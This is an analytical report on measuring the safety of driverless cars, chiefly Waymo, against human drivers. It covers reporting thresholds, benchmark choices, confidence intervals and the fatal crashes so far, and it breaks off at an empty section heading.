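In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, mainly so that it could spot defects. Until June 2025, almost any physical contact counted as a crash. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than a set amount of damage, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even those crashes, often to avoid a higher insurance premium. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

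In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to compare automated and human-driven cars on the same basis. They began with 1,692 reports on highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and narrowed them down in four steps.

| What remained | Number | What the researchers took out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate incidents | 977 | Duplicate reports and updates |
| Crashes in scope | 736 | Incidents off public roads, with the automation off, or too slight to be crashes, and two without a usable description |
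| Police-reportable crashes, or possibly so | 159 | 577 minor contacts |
| Crashes of driverless Waymos | 64 | 70 crashes of other companies' cars and 25 of Waymos under human supervision |

In the third and most important step, the researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Repair cost alone would have been a poor test, because a light knock can break a costly sensor. They always treated a crash as reportable if it set off an airbag, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was usually not enough. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 "maybe", and kept both groups.

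Counting 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in scope would raise its rate to 7.4, or 83% above the human rate, but this would compare even trivial contacts with crashes that people reported to the police. Counting only the 25 clearly reportable crashes would give a rate of 0.5, or 88% below the human rate, but this would favour Waymo by excluding every doubtful case.

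This result depends so much on judgement that it needs a second assessment. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written version of the same test to the federal reports. On a sample matched to the IIHS one, the model marked 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in proportion gives about 79, which shrinks the reduction from 68% to 61%. However, the operators write the crash descriptions and can leave out details. The model marked 17.9% of crashes in which an airbag deployed as not reportable because the description didn't mention the airbag.

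The human crash rate in the IIHS comparison includes only crashes that people reported. If they failed to report some crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, that rate is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than 68%.

Waymo handles the problem differently on its Safety Impact hub, a public web page that compares its driverless cars with human drivers. It assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from police records, so it divides the recorded number by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes reported on the hub would be about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary by city.

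An analyst can avoid most of this by counting only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag, but then has far fewer to count. Tow-aways are a less objective measure, because companies tow an automated car that cannot resume driving by itself, whatever the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in the federal data in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the automated car was usually stationary when the other hit it.

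### The rule change of June 2025

Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report most minor collisions. Typically, these are cases where another vehicle hits an automated car, the damage is under $1,000, and nobody needs hospital treatment or a tow, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies must still report collisions with damage under $1,000 if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

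The new threshold is closer to the one for human drivers, which makes comparisons easier, but the change creates three traps:

- Reports per mile will fall in mid-2025 even if the cars drive exactly as before. The automated car was stationary in 429 of the 736 crashes in the IIHS sample, so the drop could be large.
- Minor knocks that the automated car gives stay in the data, while many of those it receives drop out. It will therefore seem to have become the striking vehicle more often.
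- The criteria NHTSA lists cover an injury to someone in a car only if that person goes to hospital. A passenger with a sore neck in a struck car with $800 of damage may no longer appear, although Waymo's hub aims to count injuries of any severity.

The last gap is probably small, because few crashes both injure someone and do so little damage. An analyst can check this by counting the same outcome, such as airbag crashes, before and after the change.

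### Crashes or crashed vehicles

Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash and two crashed vehicles in 200 miles of driving. The crash-level rate is 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, and the vehicle-level rate is 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

Now suppose an automated car also travels 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet. Its operator records one crash in 100 miles. An analyst who compares this with the human crash-level rate of 0.5 per 100 miles would conclude that the automated car crashes twice as often, even though each of the three drivers, human or machine, had one crash in 100 miles. The rates differ because the human statistics include the miles of both cars in a crash, while the fleet's records include only the miles of its own car.

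The mistake is easy to make because government summaries often count crashes rather than vehicles. In Waymo's example, the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The error is a factor of about 1.8 rather than 2 because some crashes involve only one vehicle. Teoh and colleagues used vehicle-level rates for both sides of the comparison. If they had used a crash-level human rate, their 68% reduction would have been about 43%.

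The federal reports on automated cars give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, so they can't be used to count injured people per mile, which would seem closer to what matters. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in large losses, because a crash that injures ten people looks the same as a crash that injures one.

Some companies publish miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. The two figures contain the same information, but differences in miles per crash can mislead. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash adds the same 250,000 miles as going from 250,000 to 500,000, but it cuts the crash rate by a quarter rather than a half.

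### City and road type

Waymo puts the human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Both leave out freeways. The fivefold gap has several causes:

- **Area.** IIHS used the whole urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo offered no driverless rides at the time. Waymo used data for the counties it serves.
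- **Weighting.** Waymo weights each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. Its taxis go where customers are, mostly in dense districts with more crashes per mile.
- **Underreporting.** Waymo's correction raises the benchmark by 47%. Without it, 6.71 would be about 4.6.
- **Period.** The IIHS figures for San Francisco cover 2022 to 2024. Waymo's hub includes driving up to June 2026, and the weights change as the service spreads.

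The correction explains a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of 3.6 for the other causes combined. Neither source gives enough detail to separate their effects.

Waymo's own injury rate in San Francisco is also higher on its hub (0.67 per million miles) than in the IIHS study (0.31). This is partly because the hub counts any alleged injury, including the kind of complaint that the IIHS researchers usually judged too slight for a police report.

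| Injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark, Waymo | Reduction, Waymo | Human benchmark, IIHS | Reduction, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 76% |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 77% |
| All cities studied | 3.77 | 82% | 1.49 | 81% |

The two sources give almost the same reduction across all cities. The match is partly luck, since Waymo's figures are more favourable to the company than the other source's in San Francisco and less favourable in the other two cities. Still, two quite different methods both show large reductions throughout the table, which is better evidence than either would be alone.

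Waymo's benchmark is better for estimating what would have happened if people had driven the same trips, because quiet streets across the bay are a poor guide to driving in downtown San Francisco. Waymo publishes the data behind it, but it depends on a more elaborate model, and the IIHS area is easier for an outsider to define and check.

The overall IIHS benchmark weights each city by how much people drive there, which doesn't match Waymo's mix of cities. Los Angeles makes up 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles lowers the injury reduction from 81% to about 79%.

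Neither source adjusts for time of day or for the exact mix of roads. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do, the human benchmark is too low. For severe injuries, the mix of roads may make the benchmark too high, because about a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where collisions do more harm, and none of Waymo's did.

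### Which human

The human benchmark can be the average driver, an attentive and sober driver, a professional, or someone in a new car, and the choice changes what the comparison measures.

Comparing the machine with the average driver shows how the number of crashes would change if the machine took over part of today's driving. This benchmark should include drunk, tired and distracted drivers because they are on the road now. Both IIHS and Waymo use it, partly because the data exist.

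An attentive, sober driver is the right benchmark for judging whether a machine drives as well as a person should, a question a court might ask about a single crash. Nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so analysts cannot easily calculate such a driver's crash rate. They simulate the driver instead. BriefsFinance's *Waymo Built A New Model To Compare Its Robotaxis To Humans* (2026) describes the Reference Driver, a model that Waymo developed with researchers at TU Delft. It imitates how a careful person would act in the seconds before a crash. Analysts can use it to test whether a careful driver would have avoided a given collision, but not to estimate how often such a driver would crash.

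Professional drivers are a useful benchmark because a robotaxi often replaces a taxi or an Uber, whose driver may be better or worse than average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared Uber drivers in San Francisco with driverless and supervised automated cars. Such comparisons are rare, and according to Waymo, no public source gives both crashes and mileage for ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

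A benchmark of new human-driven cars separates the effect of the automated driver from that of the vehicle. Waymo's cars are newer than most, and new cars brake automatically and protect people better. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with only recent human-driven models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage in insurance claims. The same figures imply that the recent models had roughly 15% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car, a benefit available without robotaxis.

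The choice of human benchmark also affects how much risk of disaster seems acceptable. In the two-fleet example, automation prevents 4 of the 5 deaths a year in separate crashes, and the break-even probability is 4%. Suppose attentive, sober drivers would have had only 3 deaths over the same miles. Compared with them, the automated fleet prevents 2 deaths a year, and the break-even probability falls to 2%. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis next year should normally use the average driver. If it could cut drunk driving by other means, the stricter benchmark shows what automation would add.

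### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but a robotaxi on its way to a customer may have none. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty. Six of the 31 crashes with empty cars caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers.

Jang estimated how much empty cars affect the apparent severity of driverless crashes. Among the driverless crashes he compared, which included other companies' cars, 28.1% injured someone, compared with 65.6% of crashes involving human-driven vehicles, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When he left out the empty cars, the share with an injury rose to 43.8% and the gap fell to 21.8 points, so occupancy explains about 42% of the original gap. The adjustment is imperfect, since trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

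The 42% applies to the share of crashes that injure someone, so an analyst should not subtract it from the reduction in injury crashes per mile. By a rough calculation from the IIHS figures, the number of crashes with a known or possible injury would have risen from 21 to about 29 if the 31 empty cars had carried passengers and had injuries as often as the other 33. Raising Waymo's injury rate by the same proportion would reduce its advantage from 81% to about 74%.

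The airbag data support this. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, the same reduction as for injury crashes.

The effect biases estimates of how well the machine drives, because an empty driver's seat means one less person to injure, regardless of the machine's skill. But if the goal is to reduce injuries in a city, having no driver to injure is a real benefit, provided that the car replaces a trip a person would have driven.

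The benefit is smaller if robotaxis add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that enough extra traffic could reverse it. Waymo says total crashes would rise if driving increased by more than 80%, which understates its own case. At 18% of the human injury rate, its cars could drive 5.5 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk may not replace any human-driven miles, and then any crash the robotaxi has is an extra one. Crashes per vehicle mile don't show which kind of trip was replaced. An analyst who can get the data should also calculate injuries per passenger trip, including those that occur on the empty miles before and after each ride.

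### Operators that publish no mileage

The IIHS researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. They also found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. Without knowing how many miles these cars drove, we can't tell from the counts whether either company was safer than Waymo or human drivers.

In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its reporting order, which it described as an early-warning system for defects and not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to request mileage reporting. Waymo supports fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), but legislation in Congress has stalled.

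A company can also publish its mileage without a usable count of harm. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports one such claim, from the company's July 2026 earnings call. "Notable" has no standard meaning. Even if it meant any crash with an injury, human drivers in the IIHS study would have averaged only about 0.6 such crashes over the same distance.

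### A statistic that mixes roads and drivers

Tesla's better-known claim concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that needs an attentive driver. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by a blogger critical of the company (Motorhead, 2026), reports the November 2026 version of the claim, that cars using FSD have "9x fewer major collisions" than human drivers.

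Like the record of any supervised system, FSD's record cannot show how the software would perform without supervision. Tesla's leaders have nevertheless used figures from supervised driving to promote the technology. According to a letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla's finance chief called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one after the company launched its robotaxi service in Austin.

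Tesla also counts different harms on the two sides of the comparison. For its own cars, it counts crashes in which an airbag deployed. For the US average, it uses federal data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, which include many milder collisions. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old. Carrier Management (2026) reported that ten researchers who reviewed Tesla's statistics considered them misleading marketing.

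Road type also distorts the comparison. Suppose people and FSD both have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 on other roads. If people do 70% of their driving off the highway, their overall rate is 3.1. According to Tesla's October 2026 report, FSD did 42% of its miles off the highway, which would give it an overall rate of 2.26. FSD would seem 27% safer than people, even though the two are equally safe on each type of road. The share had been 36% a year earlier, so in this example FSD's overall rate would have risen by 9% over the year with no change in how it drives.

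Tesla now publishes separate figures for highways and other roads, which Koopman called a good start. But the federal data aren't split this way, so Tesla divided the US average using the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars. If crashes in other cars follow a different pattern, both of the resulting US figures are wrong.

Tesla acknowledges some of these limits and puts more weight on a comparison between its cars with FSD on and its cars under manual control. That comparison uses the same crash definition and vehicles from one manufacturer. But drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and may avoid it in heavy rain or on a confusing street. They can also take over just before a crash. Tesla assigns a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds.

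### Questions to put to any published rate

- What is the least serious event that counts, and is it the same on both sides? If not, look for a more serious outcome that both sides record, such as an airbag deployment.
- How many human crashes are missing, and has the analyst corrected for them? Ask for the result with and without the correction.
- Did the reporting rules change during the period?
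- Does the rate count crashes, crashed vehicles or injured people?
- Do the human miles come from the same streets, types of road and hours of the day? A national average is rarely good enough for a service in a few cities.
- Which human is the benchmark, and does that person match the decision the reader has to make?
- Was a person supervising the machine, on board or remotely, and who gets the credit when that person steps in?
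- How many of the vehicles were empty, and what would their passengers otherwise have done?
- Who counted the miles and the crashes, and can an outsider repeat the calculation?

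## Calculate the difference in rates and how certain it is

Once both rates cover the same kind of event, an analyst can calculate how much of the difference between them could be due to chance. That depends mostly on how many events the automated fleet has had. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 are enough to settle the comparison for injuries on the streets where the company drives, but not for deaths.

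### From three crashes to a range

According to Waymo's hub, its cars had 94.8% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had 3 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58. The rates for each city fit this, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

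If the cars drove another 271.3 million miles in exactly the same way, they would probably not have exactly 3 serious crashes again. The Poisson distribution describes how much such a count varies by chance, provided that the events are independent and happen at a steady average rate. If the average is μ, the chance of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With an average of 3, the chance of exactly 3 events is 22%, and the chance of none is 5%.

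The analyst has to estimate the true average from the observed count. If the true average were 8.8, a count of 3 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and if it were 0.6, a count of 3 or more would have the same chance. The range from 0.6 to 8.8 is therefore the exact 95% confidence interval for a count of 3. Intervals calculated this way contain the true average at least 95% of the time.

Dividing both ends of the interval by 58 puts Waymo's rate of serious crashes between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Chance variation in the human crash count adds little uncertainty, because people drive billions of miles in these cities. When Waymo tested this, the interval barely changed once the human benchmark covered more than 100 million miles.

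A common shortcut calculates the uncertainty range as the count plus or minus about twice its square root. For a count of 3, that gives a range from −0.4 to 6.4, but a negative number of crashes is impossible. The shortcut works well for counts above about 30.

The interval also does not account for uncertainty in the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. IIHS's benchmark for injury crashes was 60% lower than Waymo's. If the benchmark for serious crashes were also lowered by 60%, human drivers would have had 23 serious crashes, and the reduction would be 87%, with an interval from 62% to 97%. This test is harsh because part of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from a correction for unreported crashes, which Waymo does not apply to serious injuries.

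The count of 3 serious crashes could also be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report says so, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. If three unknown crashes were serious, the count would double to 6. With that count and the lower benchmark, the top of the interval would still be only 57% of the human rate.

### The reduction at each level of severity

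The same method gives an interval for every outcome. The counts for Waymo's hub in this table follow from its published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Driverless Waymos | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
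| Any injury (IIHS) | 14 | 74 | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS) | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 75% |

For the more common outcomes, chance is no longer the main source of uncertainty. The confidence interval for any injury on Waymo's hub is about six percentage points wide, while removing the correction for unreported human crashes lowers the estimated reduction by eight points. Another 100 million miles would narrow the interval but wouldn't show whether that correction is right.

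The measured reduction is larger for serious injuries than for all injuries. It would be smaller if driverless cars avoided minor crashes but had unusually violent ones when they failed. The IIHS data show the same pattern, with 63% fewer crashes without injuries and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The types of crash explain much of this. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had by Waymo's benchmark. It had 2 injury crashes involving a single vehicle, compared with an expected 72. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. Rear-end collisions in city traffic are often mild, so a fleet that still has many of them but few of the other types will have milder crashes on average.

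The other vehicle probably hit the Waymo in most of these rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The interval for the 40% figure runs from 65% less to 3% more, so that difference could be due to chance.

### Differences between cities

IIHS's overall figure of 68% fewer police-reportable crashes combines four cities with quite different results.

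| City | Driverless Waymos | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The interval is so wide that the Austin result provides almost no evidence about whether Waymo crashes more or less often than people there.

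The gap between the crash reductions in Phoenix and San Francisco is too large to be explained by chance, since the two intervals do not overlap. Most of it seems to come from the human crash records, which show 4.63 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting a crash probably raises the recorded human rate in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities were similar, at 1.10 and 1.56, though its cars may drive worse in San Francisco. For injury crashes, where damage thresholds matter less, the reductions are much closer, at 81% and 76%.

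### The rule of three

With no events, the lower end of the interval is zero and only the upper end is informative. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of no events in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so at 95% confidence the rate could be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

A record of zero serious crashes is weak evidence of safety if human drivers would have had very few over the same distance. Waymo's blog series *From the road* (June 2026) reported no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where typical human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet with the human crash rate would have a 30% chance of the same record, and by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate there is 2.5 times the human rate. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, but human drivers would have had about ten there. A fleet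 with the human rate would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of that record.

The best-known use of the rule is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2016. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to drive 275 million.

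That was their easiest test. They also calculated how many miles a fleet would need if some deaths occurred:

- 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate similar to the human one to within 20%, because that precision takes about 96 deaths
- 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers really is safer
- 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it
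- 215 billion miles to have the same chance if the fleet had only 5% fewer deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars, and they were right about fleets of 100 cars. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, about ten times as much as the fleet they imagined. At that pace, it passed 275 million miles in early July 2026 and would need about 50 more years to reach 11 billion.

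Large improvements also take far fewer miles to show than small ones, which is why the injury results became clear so early. Suppose driverless cars had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, roughly in line with Waymo's reduction for all injuries. By an exact Poisson calculation, about 580 million miles would then give an 87% chance of showing that they were safer.

In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020) objected that RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, and two companies had relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes, he found that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China would need only millions of miles, but that Sweden's much safer roads would require 1.9 billion. The objection does little to weaken Kalra and Paddock's figure of 5 billion miles,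 because they expected about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to work. It does not apply to their figure of 275 million miles, which they calculated without the normal distribution. The two sides disagree mostly because they set out to prove improvements of different sizes.

Waymo's 275 million miles do not pass the easiest test, which requires zero deaths. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also the wrong benchmark for a fleet, because it counts people killed on all roads, including freeways, while a fleet's record counts its vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been involved in 1.1 fatal crashes on average over the 50 million miles in the study, so there was about a one-in-three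 chance of recording none even if they were no safer than human drivers.

### The fatal crashes so far

By August 2026, driverless Waymos had been in three fatal crashes, according to the Texas law firm Reyes Law.

In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed a dog and a passenger in another vehicle. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described it as the first fatal crash in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

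In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo as it turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit a man crossing the street and threw him about 30 feet into the opposite lane. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an empty Waymo had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph when the man struck its side. Much of this account comes from Waymo, but police also said nobody was at fault.

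There may since have been a fourth. On 16 November 2026, a speeding car hit a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* lists one person with life-threatening injuries, reportedly the driver of the speeding car.

The crashes in San Francisco and Tempe fall within the areas and period that Waymo's hub covers. At IIHS's human rate, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 6 fatal involvements. Waymo had two, which is 67% fewer, but the interval runs from 96% fewer to 21% more. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a record this good about 6% of the time. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths but does not prove it, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

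One more fatal crash can change the result. With two fatal involvements, Waymo would need about 286 million miles to show at 95% confidence that its rate was below 2.2 per 100 million miles, a total it probably reached in late July. With three, it would need about 352 million. An analyst who recalculates every month and stops at the first favourable result will find a false improvement more often than the intended 5% of the time, so it is better to set the test dates in advance.

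By Waymo's definition, both fatal crashes belong among the 3 serious crashes on its hub, if the company obtained the police reports. That is a surprisingly large share. For human drivers, comparing the IIHS and Waymo benchmarks suggests that only about one serious crash in ten is fatal. The high share could be chance, or some crashes with serious but nonfatal injuries may still be marked "unknown". Either way, the 95% reduction in serious crashes should not be quoted as a reduction in deaths.

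In all three fatal crashes, another vehicle struck first, which fits the wider record. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and injured someone or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, someone else ran into the Waymo, and 48 of those were rear-end collisions. Of the other six, two involved no contact with the Waymo, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in four.

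A fair comparison that excludes crashes started by others from Waymo's record must also exclude them from the human record. With those crashes excluded, Waymo has caused no deaths in 271 million miles. If human drivers started half of their fatal involvements, or 1.1 per 100 million miles, they would have started about 3 over this distance, and the chance of seeing none at that rate would be 5%. That would be borderline evidence of an improvement, but the one-half share is invented. The analyst would also have chosen the test after seeing the crashes, which makes a striking result easier to find.

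Simulation is another way to study deaths without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the cars avoid familiar causes of death, but reconstructing human drivers' crashes cannot reveal causes that only the software would introduce.

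Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answers "We Don't Know". That is still correct for deaths, but it is too pessimistic for injuries on city streets in the places where Waymo has driven most, because Waymo's injury rate there is lower than the human rate under any reasonable choice of benchmark.

### What a pooled rate hides

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of the software, in five metropolitan areas, over several years. Waymo pools them because smaller groups of miles would produce wider intervals, and points out that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine different manufacturers' systems. Pooling makes sense for measuring the fleet's effect on safety so far, but a passenger tomorrow will ride with the latest software, which may have driven only a small share of those miles.

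Subtracting an older edition of the hub from the newest one isolates the recent miles. Waymo's edition through December 2025 covered 170.7 million miles, and the remaining 100 million or so are nearly all from the first half of 2026.

| Outcome | Through December 2025: actual and expected | Since then: actual and expected | Reduction since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 and 38 | 0 and 20 | 100% |
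| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 47 and 277 | 33 and 160 | 79% |
| Any injury | 119 and 663 | 64 and 361 | 82% |

Because the hub rounds its percentages, the counts for airbags and injuries could be off by a few. The injury reduction is the same as before, and the small change for airbags could easily be due to chance. By the rule of three, zero serious crashes when 20 were expected means a reduction of at least 85%. But police reports are most likely to be missing for recent crashes, so the count of serious crashes may rise.

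A change of roads is harder to account for than a change of software. The hub's comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a statistical test. On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) cites the company's statement that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Even a large number of miles on city streets provides little evidence of how the cars handle a closed lane at 65 mph.

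A freeway crash in October 2025 shows what the rates can leave out. Because of a routing error, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways drove onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past it. After more than two minutes, an SUV steering around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

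The hub's comparison does not count this crash against Waymo, because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. Requiring contact is reasonable because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that were not hit. But stopping in a dangerous place may be a more typical failure for driverless cars than for human drivers. If so, the rule excludes a larger share of the harm that driverless cars cause.

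New cities raise the same problem. According to the August instalment of Waymo's *From the road* (2026), Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone on 4 August 2026 and planned to start driverless tests on freeways there soon. Dallas is not one of the hub's five areas. The consistent injury reductions elsewhere are a reason to expect a similar result on Dallas's surface streets, but confirming it requires a count from Dallas.

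### Monitoring a system that keeps changing

After an update, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give the older miles. Suppose an update triples Waymo's rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 2 per million miles. In the next week, the cars drive 4 million miles and have 8 injury crashes, compared with 2.7 expected at the old rate. Pooling all the miles equally raises the estimated rate only from 0.67 to 0.69, a change too small to notice. Giving each older mile a tenth of the weight of a new one raises the estimate to 0.85, and using only the new miles raises it to 2. The right weight depends on how much the update changed, so the analyst should show the result for several weights.

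The weekly count gives a much clearer warning than the pooled rate. At the old rate, 8 or more injury crashes would happen by chance in about one week in 150. If the operator investigated every such week, it would have a false alarm about once every three years. If the rate tripled, each week would have about a 55% chance of setting off the alarm. A rise of only 50% would take about 20 weeks to detect, on average. To catch smaller changes sooner, quality-control engineers add up each week's excess over the expected count and raise the alarm when the running total passes a limit.

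Serious injuries are far too rare to show quickly whether an update has changed their rate. At Waymo's current rate, one occurs about every 90 million miles, or every five months. Even if an update tripled the rate, the first serious crash would take about seven weeks to occur on average, and one crash would not be enough to show that the rate had risen.

An operator can also install an update on part of the fleet and compare those cars with the rest. Both groups drive the same streets in the same weather, so this avoids most of the problems with human benchmarks. But the comparison is slow, because a tenth of Waymo's fleet would have only about one injury crash a month. Operators must therefore rely mainly on tests before release. Waymo says it checks each release against a set of safety criteria before the cars use it in public.

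Outsiders see the results much later. Waymo published its figures through March 2026 on 24 June, after its cars had driven about 50 million more miles. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month for each location, with driverless and supervised miles kept separate. They also want federal crash records that researchers can use immediately, because reading every crash description by hand takes too long as fleets grow. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that change with the evidence, with pilot projects and scheduled safety reviews, because they expected the technology and its social and economic setting to change quickly. The human benchmark also changes. US traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

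### Operators with less evidence

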